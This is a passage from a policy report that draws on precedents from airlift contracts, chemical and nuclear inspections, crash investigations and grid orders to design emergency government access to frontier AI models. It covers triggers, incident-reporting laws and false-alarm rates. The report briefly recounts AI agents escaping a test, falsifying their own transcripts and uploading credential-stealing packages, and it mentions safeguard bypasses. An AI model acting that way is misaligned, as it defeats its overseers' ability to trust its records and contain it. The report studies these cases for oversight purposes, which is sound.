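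By most measures it worked. GAO's *Military Airlift* (1992) reports that the fleet carried a quarter of the air cargo and almost 700,000 passengers, nearly two thirds of everyone the operation moved by air. The military paid about $1.5 billion for this. Air Force officials estimated that buying enough aircraft to do the same job would have cost between $15 billion and $50 billion.

The contracts worked less well than the aircraft. GAO found that many airlines had belonged for years without ever expecting a call-up and had not thought through what one would cost them.

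Insurance was the most urgent problem. Ordinary policies exclude war zones, and the Air Force's own indemnity programme did not take effect until the day of activation. Airlines that volunteered in the first two weeks sometimes flew without full cover, and some cut back their offers as a result. AI developers that help early could easily end up with less protection too. A developer that starts sharing logs before formal activation needs the same confidentiality and liability terms as one that starts afterwards, or its lawyers will tell it to wait.

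Airlines claimed $99.1 million for extra costs such as hazard pay and delays on the route. The contracts did not list which extra costs the military would cover, and in September 1992, sixteen months after the call-up ended, claims worth $72.8 million were still open. Some cargo customers had meanwhile signed long-term contracts with foreign carriers, and the government refused to pay for lost market share. It seems unlikely to be more generous to a developer that withdraws a model for two weeks and loses customers to a rival.

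The airlines also objected when the Air Force asked partners in joint ventures to certify each other's claims, because this meant showing their costs to competitors. Several said they might pledge fewer aircraft in future. The next contract, which the military had planned to run for three years, shrank to nine months.

Airlines complained that activated aircraft sat idle and earned nothing, so the Air Force proposed guaranteeing them eight hours of use a day. Air Mobility Command, which runs the programme, later raised the guarantee to at least 12 hours. An AI protocol will probably also need revising after its first use, and the parties could agree in advance to reopen the terms then.

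The loss of Pan Am's aircraft was harder to repair. The government had paid $563 million to adapt 19 of the airline's Boeing 747s for military cargo, but Pan Am declared bankruptcy in January 1991, during the war. By late 1992 only five of those aircraft were still in the fleet. An AI developer could also fail, or sell a model to another company, so a protocol's duties should pass to whoever ends up holding the weights.

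Later call-ups were smaller. The military used the passenger aircraft in stage I from February to June 2003, at the start of the Iraq war. On 22 August 2021 it activated stage I again for the evacuation of Afghanistan. *Defense Secretary Orders US Airlines to Help With Evacuation* (Defense One, 2021) notes that this was only the third activation ever. The Department of Defense (2021) asked six airlines for 18 aircraft. The aircraft began flying the next day, according to Janes' *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions*, and carried evacuees onward from staging bases without going into Kabul. The Pentagon announced this limit with the activation, so the airlines knew from the start that they would not be asked to fly there. A developer granting operational access would want the same early assurance about what the government would not ask it to do.

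### Competitors who need permission to cooperate

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is best known for letting the president compel companies to supply goods, but section 708 also lets the government bring competitors together to plan for a crisis and protects them from antitrust claims that might follow. For example, three mask manufacturers could be breaking competition law if they agreed among themselves which hospitals each would supply, but they would have a defence if they did so under an approved voluntary agreement.

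The antitrust protection is a defence rather than an immunity, so someone can still sue, and the company must then show that it was acting within the agreement. The section also offers a defence to companies that break a contract mainly because of emergency action under such an agreement. A developer that cut off paying customers at the government's request might find this second defence more useful.

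The main recent example is the agreement on pandemic medical supplies sponsored by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA's draft text, *Voluntary Agreement*, required its administrator to consult the health secretary, the attorney general and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. In May 2020, FEMA (2020) gave public notice of an open meeting and invited comments. The attorney general then had to find that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved with a less anticompetitive agreement or with no agreement at all. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* contains that finding. FEMA announced the agreement in August.

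About three months passed between the call for a meeting and the finished agreement, during the emergency it was meant to address. More detailed "plans of action" came later. FEMA's *Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2021), published that May, added four of them. The plans eventually covered protective equipment, diagnostics, drugs, devices, medical gases and transport, according to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

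The companies share information and help plan supplies, but unlike the airlines they do not have to provide a fixed quantity within a fixed number of hours. Much of the work consisted of meetings. FEMA's *Meetings To Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement* (2022), for example, announced a two-hour session on healthcare supply chains in March 2022. In return for cooperating, the companies get legal protection and a better understanding of what the government needs. At launch, FEMA expected the agreement to last five years. ASPR's website lists it as current, but anyone citing it as still in force should check whether FEMA renewed it in 2025.

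Section 708 is relevant mainly when several developers have to act together. It adds little when one developer gives CAISI access to one model, because no competitors are involved. If a jailbreak worked on every leading model, the developers might want to exchange the prompts, block the same accounts and all delay releases until they had a fix. Competition authorities investigate this kind of agreement to delay products. If the developers already had an approved agreement with a dormant plan of action, their lawyers would have less to worry about during the crisis.

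FEMA's process also shows that a government can negotiate emergency terms with industry partly in public. The White House has withheld its entire framework for frontier models, but it could publish the procedure, since secrecy matters most for the prompts and test results.

### Virus samples for vaccines

Early in 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's (WHO) laboratory network. It objected that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After four years of talks, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It covers flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal flu or other diseases.

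The framework relies on standard contracts. One governs the movement of samples between laboratories in the WHO's network. Another applies to outsiders, including drug companies, that want samples from the network. A manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral drugs that signs it must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it comes off the production line, or reserve at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. The percentage can be negotiated between 5% and 20%. Other options involve antiviral drugs or licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year towards its running costs.

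The companies receive their benefit in ordinary times, and their main obligation takes effect in a pandemic. They have no deadline in hours for meeting it, but because the WHO is owed a share of current production, it should receive doses at the same time as other customers. Nobody knows whether this would work in practice, since there has been no flu pandemic since 2011 and the framework did not cover COVID-19. Governments might well block exports of vaccine made on their territory, whatever the manufacturer had signed.

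The WHO's members are now trying to extend the idea to other diseases. The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO adopted on 20 May 2025, sets higher quotas. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least 10% as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. But the agreement leaves the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and countries cannot sign it until they have adopted the annex.

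WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed in November that the target for finishing the annex had moved from May 2026 to May 2027. In September, negotiators had still not settled what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", or whether to exclude flu viruses, which have their own framework. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush. An AI protocol that announced a right of access but left the trigger to be defined later could be delayed in the same way.

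Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the negotiators, argues that trading access for benefits gives little leverage, because companies can often get a pathogen from another source. It may also be impractical to prove which sample or genetic sequence a company used. Love would instead attach the duty to share benefits to permission to sell the product, which manufacturers want and governments control.

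With AI, the developer has something nobody else can supply, so the government has to offer something in return. The obvious candidates are test results and classified intelligence about attackers, and the intelligence is hard to get elsewhere. Love's alternative is not currently available in the United States because Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement for releasing a model. The government has some leverage as a customer, as it does with the airlines.

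### Where a model differs

Before the airline scheme was first activated, Chenoweth (1990, *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet*) considered whether it could serve as a pattern for military use of commercial space systems and concluded that what works for airlines may or may not transfer. For AI, the answer depends largely on whether officials want to use a model or examine one.

The airline scheme fits operational access quite well. If one airline can't send a Boeing 767, another can, and capable models are interchangeable to a similar degree, as Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model showed. Several developers could pledge accounts, computing power and support staff for defenders, and the government could call on whichever suited the attack. But the developers would need spare capacity to honor the pledge. Aviation Week's *Widebody Underproduction May Hamper Civil Reserve Air Fleet* reported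 that the head of the Air Force's airlift command warned in November 2026 that a shortage of new wide-body aircraft could weaken the reserve fleet.

If officials need to examine a particular model, for example to learn why it broke into a company's network, they can't use another developer's model instead. The government therefore can't rely on a pool of volunteers and needs terms with every developer whose model might be involved. A standard contract would make this easier, particularly if, like the flu framework, it set a fixed minimum and let developers choose how to meet it. One developer might give officials remote access to a version with reduced safeguards, while another might set up a secure room at its own offices.

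An agreement on AI models could also use stages, but they would have to be based on the kind of access officials need. Each stage of the air fleet supplies more aircraft, so a bigger war calls for a higher stage. With a model, officials might first get its logs, then a version with reduced safeguards, and then its weights. These are different things, each more dangerous to lose than the last. Officials might need only the logs in a very grave emergency, yet have to test the model itself to answer a question in a modest one. If access rose with the severity of the crisis, as it does in the airlines' stages, officials would sometimes receive far more than they needed.

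A 24-hour deadline is realistic for an airline because its aircraft already exist and its crews fly them every day. A developer could deliver a reduced-safeguard version of a model that quickly only if it had prepared one in advance and kept it secure. Otherwise, the protocol would have to allow time to make one.

The airline contracts are least helpful on how access ends. The military can't use an aircraft after releasing it, but weights and test transcripts stay wherever someone has copied them. A deactivation date therefore does little unless the agreement also requires deletion and provides a way to check it. Virus samples are a closer comparison because they are dangerous to store, laboratories can grow more of them, and their genetic sequences can be sent as computer files. Love's doubts about tracing sequences also apply to weights, which is a good reason to keep weights on the developer's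 servers whenever remote testing will answer the question.

All of these schemes also assume that the company did not cause the emergency, as was true of the airlines when Iraq invaded Kuwait. A developer whose model has just attacked another company may face lawsuits, and the officials asking for its logs may be collecting evidence against it. Peacetime contracts and early intelligence are unlikely to make such a company hand over everything quickly, so the rules other fields use for inspecting a party under suspicion are a better guide.

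## How other fields handle urgent inspections and interventions

Some officials have the right to enter a facility, or to direct its operator, within hours or days. Inspectors can demand entry to a suspected chemical weapons site, and nuclear inspectors can enter part of a nuclear site with two hours' notice. Air crash investigators can seize wreckage, and ministers can give orders to power companies.

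### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not, and requires the accused state to let the inspectors in.

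The request has to name the treaty provision in doubt and include the information behind the suspicion. The OPCW's director-general passes it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the team lands. The treaty's Verification Annex, which the same site carries as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, then sets these deadlines, counted from the team's arrival in the country:

- By hour 12, the host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site.
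- By hour 24, the host accepts the perimeter that the accuser asked for, or proposes another that encloses it.
- By hour 36, the host brings the team to the perimeter, where inspectors take over the exit records and may sample air and soil.
- By hour 108, the host gives the team access inside.

Even with the shortest notice, inspectors might wait five days to get in. Access is usually much faster at sites the host has already declared, where the team reaches the perimeter within 24 hours and enters after a briefing of at most three hours. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. Inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base.

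The treaty also protects states from malicious requests. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three quarters of its members consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused can't vote. Preparations continue while the council considers the request, so a divided council can't block an inspection by failing to decide. Afterwards, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost.

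No state had requested a challenge inspection as of July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead asked for ad hoc missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 before resorting to airstrikes.

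In March 2026, five European states asked Russia for a formal clarification, a milder step than requesting a challenge inspection. The treaty allows ten days for a reply. Russia answered in eight, and France wrote to the OPCW about the matter again in May, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) records. Because there have been no challenge inspections, we can't tell whether the threat of one has deterred cheating or whether governments consider one too hostile to request.

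The OPCW's unused inspection procedure shows how easily preparations can stay incomplete. By the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies it could use. The OPCW trains its inspectors for these missions, but in November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its contributions (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

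### How managed access works

A suspected site may contain secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as a new radar or a commercial manufacturing process. Managed access lets the host protect these secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. If there are many sensitive buildings, it can ask inspectors to pick some at random to inspect.

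In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Their report assesses how far the host cooperated, so other governments are likely to learn if it hid much of the site.

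The chemical weapons treaty opened for signature in 1993. Governments then used the same term in the Additional Protocol, a nuclear inspection agreement negotiated in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) covers that negotiation.

### Two hours' notice at a nuclear site

The Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its basic inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives inspectors "complementary access" to check for undeclared nuclear material or resolve inconsistencies in the country's reports. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), the IAEA must usually give at least 24 hours' notice. The minimum falls to two hours if inspectors are already at a site and want to see another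 part of it. The shorter notice is practical because they have already travelled there and cleared security.

Managed access applies only if the host state asks for it. Article 7 of the model agreement allows it for three purposes: to stop weapons know-how from spreading, to meet safety and security rules, and to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must still let inspectors establish that there is no undeclared material. According to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the IAEA must also give the state a chance to answer questions, must protect the state's confidential information, and must report its conclusions to the state.

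The United States kept more control than this by excluding from its version locations, activities and information that the government itself decides are of direct national security significance (Federal Register, 2008). A developer with an equally broad right could exclude the model that officials wanted to examine.

Other American terms would be easier to borrow. The U.S. Code requires a separate notice for each visit, and inspectors must show credentials before they enter. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* shows that the government also put some of its protective measures in a side agreement, which it sent to the Senate with the treaty. Both sides therefore knew of at least some restrictions before any inspector arrived.

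### Letting the manufacturer help investigate a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year with about 400 employees. It manages this partly by using the staff of the companies involved. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the board can make an aircraft manufacturer or airline a "party" to an investigation if the company can supply technical experts. The Federal Aviation Administration is a party by law, but nobody else has a right to join.

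The company's experts take instructions from the NTSB. They can't be lawyers or represent insurers or claimants, and where practicable they must not have been directly involved in the accident. They help gather evidence and check the factual reports for accuracy, but they don't take part in the analysis or help write the final report. A company can submit its own theory of the cause, which the NTSB publishes, but the board members decide what the cause was.

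The NTSB's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describe an investigation as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", meant to prevent another accident and not to assign blame or liability. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of civil suits for damages. This makes it safer for a manufacturer to be candid, up to a point. The manufacturer's experts sign a form acknowledging that facts from the investigation may later come up in litigation, and the board can lose its priority over other agencies if officials suspect a crime.

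Strong legal powers back this cooperation. NTSB investigators can enter the accident site, take wreckage, copy records and issue subpoenas. They alone decide how and when to test the evidence. The aircraft's operator must preserve wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. A party that reviews its own procedures after the accident must share the findings.

Companies have clashed with the NTSB over public comments about investigations. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a Model X crash because the company had speculated publicly about the cause (NTSB, 2018). Tesla said it had withdrawn because the agreement barred it from releasing information for more than a year (Fortune, 2018). In 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed a door-plug blowout with reporters, Boeing kept its party status but lost access to the information that investigators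 were producing. The board said it would use subpoenas to get what it still needed (NTSB, *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media*, 2024). An AI developer under pressure from customers and shareholders would find it just as hard to keep quiet.

### Orders to infrastructure companies

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act allows intervention as well as inspection. *Government Assistance*, from the country's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, describes the Act's emergency powers as a last resort. The home affairs minister can authorise the head of the department to demand information from a company or direct it to take certain actions. If the prime minister and defence minister agree, a government agency can also step in to protect the company's network directly.

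The Australian Government's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* created emergency government powers for cyber incidents. As enacted, it allowed their use only if there was a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security, and no other regulatory system offered a practical response. Before directing a company to act, the minister had to conclude that the company was unwilling or unable to deal with the incident. The minister also had to consult the company first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the direction. Each authorisation to use the powers could last up to 20 days.

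The 2021 Act also exempted these decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, which leaves much of the scrutiny to Parliament. The handbook *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022) lists reports to the parliamentary intelligence committee as one of the law's provisions. The Act as compiled by the Australian Government (2026) covers critical data storage and processing, so the powers might apply to a data centre that runs a frontier model even if they did not apply to the model's developer.

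In the United States, section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders to protect the electricity grid. The law defines a grid security emergency as the occurrence or imminent danger of certain events, including a cyberattack, a solar storm or a physical attack, that seriously affect the grid's reliability. The president must first identify the emergency in writing, which counts as declaring it under Energy Department regulations. The secretary can then give orders to the grid's owners, operators and users without prior notice or a hearing.

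Utility Dive reports that each order expires within 15 days and that the secretary can reissue it only with the president's authorisation. The grid law also provides for notice to Congress, recovery of companies' costs and temporary access to classified information. Such access might have helped Anthropic understand the June order.

The table compares the five regimes.

| Regime | Notice | Who authorises | What the company or state may shield | Maximum duration | Record of use |
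|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival; up to 108 more before site access | Any member state requests it; a three-quarters vote can stop it | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | None requested by July 2025 |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours, or 2 during a visit | IAEA | Weapons know-how, security details and commercial secrets | No fixed limit | Regular |
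| US air crash investigation | None required | NTSB | Trade secrets, usually from the public but not from investigators | No fixed limit | About 2,000 aviation cases a year |
| Australian government assistance | Consultation before an order to act, unless delay would defeat its purpose | Home affairs minister; prime minister and defence minister must also agree to direct intervention | No managed-access rule | 20 days per authorisation, as enacted | None confirmed |
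| US grid security order | None required | President declares the emergency; energy secretary issues the order | Not applicable, since the order directs action | 15 days, renewable | None confirmed |

### Finding an object and testing for an ability

Chemical, nuclear and crash investigators mostly look for physical evidence, such as a banned chemical, undeclared uranium or a cracked part. Similar evidence could answer some questions in an AI emergency. Server logs can show what a model did and for whom, and access records may show whether someone copied its weights. The duty to preserve crash wreckage would work well for these records too. The chemical treaty's exit checks would be a poor fit because they exempt people and their personal cars, so a thief could carry a model's weights out on a portable drive.

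A model's dangerous abilities are harder to inspect, because nobody can reliably find them by looking through its weights. Testers have to draw them out by removing safeguards, supplying software tools and trying many different prompts. A test that finds no nerve agent in a chemical sample is fairly conclusive for that sample. When a model fails to write a working cyberattack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor prompts or run out of time. After 84 hours with a model, testers can't be sure what they have missed, whereas inspectors who spend that long in a warehouse know which rooms they have not entered.

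Managed access is more complicated for AI models, since a developer that hides part of a model's output may hide evidence of the ability inspectors are looking for. A laboratory can test for a prohibited chemical's known signature and ignore the rest of the sample, but there is no comparable list of signatures for everything a model might do.

The chemical treaty's timetable would be far too slow for an attack in progress. The IAEA's two-hour rule is a better precedent, but it depends on inspectors who are already at the site. For AI, the equivalent would be CAISI staff who had already tested the model, had working accounts and knew whom to call at the developer. Without that preparation, staff could probably do little within two hours beyond phoning the developer.

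The NTSB's method suits investigations into why a model misbehaved. METR and Redwood Research worked in a similar way at OpenAI, but the company set the terms. Under rules like the NTSB's, the government would choose the investigators and control the findings, and OpenAI's engineers would explain how the system worked.

Unlike wreckage, a model may still be running and able to cause more harm while investigators study it. The NTSB's rules state that it does not act as a first responder, and an AI protocol would similarly need someone other than the investigators to decide whether to pause the model. The grid and Australian powers are closer examples of that authority. Of the Australian powers, directing the developer seems more practical than taking over its systems, because the developer's engineers probably know how to run them better than officials do.

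Treaties or statutes back all five regimes. A voluntary protocol could copy their deadlines and confidentiality rules, but officials would still need a separate legal power to compel a developer that refused to open its systems.

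## Triggers: which events activate the protocol, and who decides

AI emergencies can be harder to recognise than an air crash, which leaves wreckage. After the July break-in at Hugging Face ended, Hugging Face and OpenAI took a week to trace it to OpenAI's models. A protocol therefore has to define its trigger, the event or finding that allows someone to activate it, in terms of what people can see in the first hour. It also has to name who decides whether to activate it, because activation starts the protocol's deadlines and duties.

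### Seven kinds of trigger

The table gives drafters seven examples of events that might justify activation. "Hour zero" is the moment when someone first suspects an emergency.

| Event | Evidence at hour zero | Who holds it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm has already occurred | Damaged systems, injured people, stolen money | Victims, police, hospitals | Proof that a model contributed |
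| Testing finds a dangerous capability | Prompts, transcripts and scores | The developer or government testers | Whether outsiders could use the ability |
| Someone steals the weights | Access records, unusual outgoing traffic | The developer, its cloud provider, sometimes an intelligence agency | Whether the thief has a complete copy |
| The developer loses control of a model | Security alerts and the model's logs | The developer; a victim may see only an intruder | What else the model has done |
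| Someone bypasses the safeguards | The prompts and the model's answers | Whoever found the technique | Whether it unlocks anything that weaker models can't do |
| An attack under way uses the model | Traffic on the victim's network, account records at the developer | The victim and the developer, with half each | A match between the two sets of records |
| Officials need a model for a wider crisis | Evidence of the crisis itself | The government | Whether the model would help |

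Harm is the easiest event to notice, but a trigger based on harm activates the protocol too late to prevent it. The victim also rarely knows which model the attacker used, if any.

A bypass is the quickest trigger to confirm, because anyone with the prompts can rerun them in minutes. Judging how much it matters is harder, as Anthropic and the White House found in June. A confirmed bypass could therefore entitle officials to an immediate test of what it unlocks, but to nothing more until they have the result.

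When a developer loses control of a model, the model's own records may be unreliable. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that about 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident and that some of them falsified their own transcripts. A trigger for loss of control should use records that the model can't edit, such as network traffic logged on a separate system.

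A wider crisis needs its own clause because the model did not cause it. Officials might want to use the model to find flaws in hospital software during a cyberattack that involved no AI. That justifies operational access only. If the clause also allowed examination, any large cyberattack would give the government a reason to inspect a developer's secrets.

### How the news reaches officials

In both emergencies of 2026, officials seem to have found out through another company before they heard from the developer. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office said that the United States had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

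Some states have begun to set up channels for reporting AI incidents. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can also report one through the secure web portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's RAISE Act, whose reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports.

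Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the type of incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists deadlines of five and ten days. After the first report, developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

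Three bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would create federal duties: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

| Law, code or bill | Ordinary deadline | Deadline if injury is imminent | Does theft of weights count if nobody is hurt? | Who receives the report |
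|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | 15 days | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | No | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | No | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code, voluntary | 2 to 15 days | No separate deadline | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | European AI Office |
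| FRONTIER Act, pending | 72 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Yes | Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act, pending | 15 days | None | Not listed, unless the model obtains its own weights | Department of Homeland Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, pending | 7 days | "Expedited", with no number of hours | Yes, including credible attempts | Commerce Department |

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, theft of weights and loss of control are reportable incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a leading model without creating a duty to report the theft. The FRONTIER Act removes the death-or-injury requirement for both.

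The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "structured testing". A developer could argue that the exclusion covers the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test, but it probably shouldn't be read that way, since the agents had left the controlled environment. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) presents the bill as following OpenAI's disclosure, but the bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement.

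### Why a 15-day report can't start an emergency response

Fifteen days is a reasonable time to write an accurate report, but it would have been too long to help anyone prevent the shutdown in June. If a 15-day deadline had started on 11 June, when Anthropic and the Treasury heard about the jailbreak, the report would have been due on 26 June, after Fable had been off for two weeks. Even a 72-hour deadline can be too long. If it had started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were responsible, it would have ended on 23 July, ten days after the intrusion ended.

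The deadlines also start late, because each runs from when the developer discovers an incident, becomes aware of one or has reason to believe one has occurred. Staff who don't recognise an incident, like OpenAI's responders on 27 June, won't think a deadline has begun.

Even when officials receive an incident report, it may not contain enough for them to act on. California and New York both ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Amending the report is optional. LawAI points out that SB 53 gives the state no power to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

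A protocol therefore needs a separate first call. For example, the developer could have one hour after a listed event to phone the government's duty desk with whatever it knows, and six hours to send a written notice. The statutory report would follow on its own schedule. The developer should start preserving its logs when it makes the call. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU code warns that relevant information is often scattered, and that systems may have overwritten it by the time a developer learns of an incident.

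Developers will call sooner if calling doesn't expose them to penalties. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, but officials could still use it to respond to the danger. Employees also need a way to report, since an engineer may see a warning that a manager would rather keep inside the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes reporter anonymity among the seven basic choices in its framework, which it applies to nine cases from safety-critical industries.

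### A precise list or a broad standard

A precise list of triggers lets staff decide quickly whether they have to call. They may not be able to do that with a vaguer test, such as SB 53's test of whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". But a list covers only the events its drafters foresaw. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and less than a year later AI agents broke into another company without injuring anybody, an event the law's list does not clearly cover. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a new definition.

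LawAI proposes making certain observable events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not harm follows. These include theft of unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, and a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own. LawAI would also let the state add categories by regulation, and would require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures so that they don't benefit from failing to look for these events.

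Vague terms can also lead to too few reports. OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but not about an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its effects on people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, and "property" may mean only physical objects. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind developers or courts.

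A broad standard is open to overuse when officials apply it. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" on a dangerous scale. Some leading models probably meet that description as soon as they go on sale. This may be acceptable in a reporting law, where meeting the standard leads only to a report. If the same standard triggered access, officials could activate the protocol whenever they liked. A capability trigger should be limited to findings that go well beyond what the developer and CAISI already knew.

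The same bill covers near misses, in which only luck prevented serious harm. These are also better suited to reports than to triggers, because officials can take several weeks to learn from a near miss and usually don't need immediate access to the model.

A workable protocol would probably combine a list of triggering events with a reserve clause for unforeseen ones. Officials who used the clause would need more signatures and a written explanation of why no listed event applied, and their access would end sooner. The parties could then decide whether to add the new event to the list.

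### How many activations would be false alarms

Suppose 200 alerts a year might justify activation, and two of them are real emergencies. A team screening the alerts passes 90% of the real emergencies and 5% of the false alarms. These numbers are illustrative, since no government or developer has published its own.

On average the team passes 1.8 of the two real cases and 9.9 of the 198 false ones, so the protocol starts about 12 times a year, and only about 15% of those activations are real. The screen is fairly accurate, but real emergencies are so rare that even a small error rate among the false alerts causes more activations than the real cases do. If 20 of the 200 alerts were real, the same screen would produce 27 activations, two thirds of them real.

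If the team had a 90% chance of catching each emergency, it would also miss at least one of the two in about 19% of years. A stricter screen would reduce false alarms but probably miss more real emergencies.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what activation involves. There are 5.5 false activations for every real one, so acting is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5.5 times as much harm in a real emergency as it causes in a false one. A phone call and an instruction to keep the logs easily pass that test. Sending a government laboratory a version of the model with reduced safeguards may not, particularly if staff have already done it for five false alarms and no longer believe the next one is real.

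### Stages based on the strength of the evidence

The solution is to begin with cheap, reversible steps and check again before taking costly ones. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet's stages reflect the size of a crisis, but these would reflect how sure people are that there is one. An illustrative version has three:

- **Alert.** The two duty desks talk, and the developer preserves its logs and a copy of the model.
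- **Check.** The developer shares the evidence behind the alert, and CAISI staff have up to six hours to test it.
- **Full activation.** The developer provides the access that officials need to answer their question.

Suppose the check catches 90% of the real cases that reach it and wrongly passes 10% of the false ones.

| Point in the process | Real cases a year | False cases a year | Share that are real |
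|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| After the first screen | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| After the check | 1.62 | 0.99 | 62% |

Full activations fall from about 12 a year to between two and three, and most are now for real events. This improvement depends on new evidence, because CAISI staff who only reread the developer's alert will tend to repeat its mistakes. They need to rerun the prompts, compare the victim's records with the developer's, or look at logs from another system.

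The check wrongly dismisses another 0.18 real emergencies a year, or about one every five or six years, and delays activation for the rest by up to six hours. That delay matters little when a tester has found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, but it could matter a great deal during an attack on hospitals or while a thief is still copying the weights.

Drafters can reduce the delay without dropping the check altogether. The developer could start preparing a model for testing at the alert stage, so that the check and preparation overlap. The protocol could also let officials skip the check when damage is continuing and two independent sources, such as a victim and the developer, report the same event. An alert dismissed after the check should stay open for a day or two in case new evidence arrives.

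### Who activates

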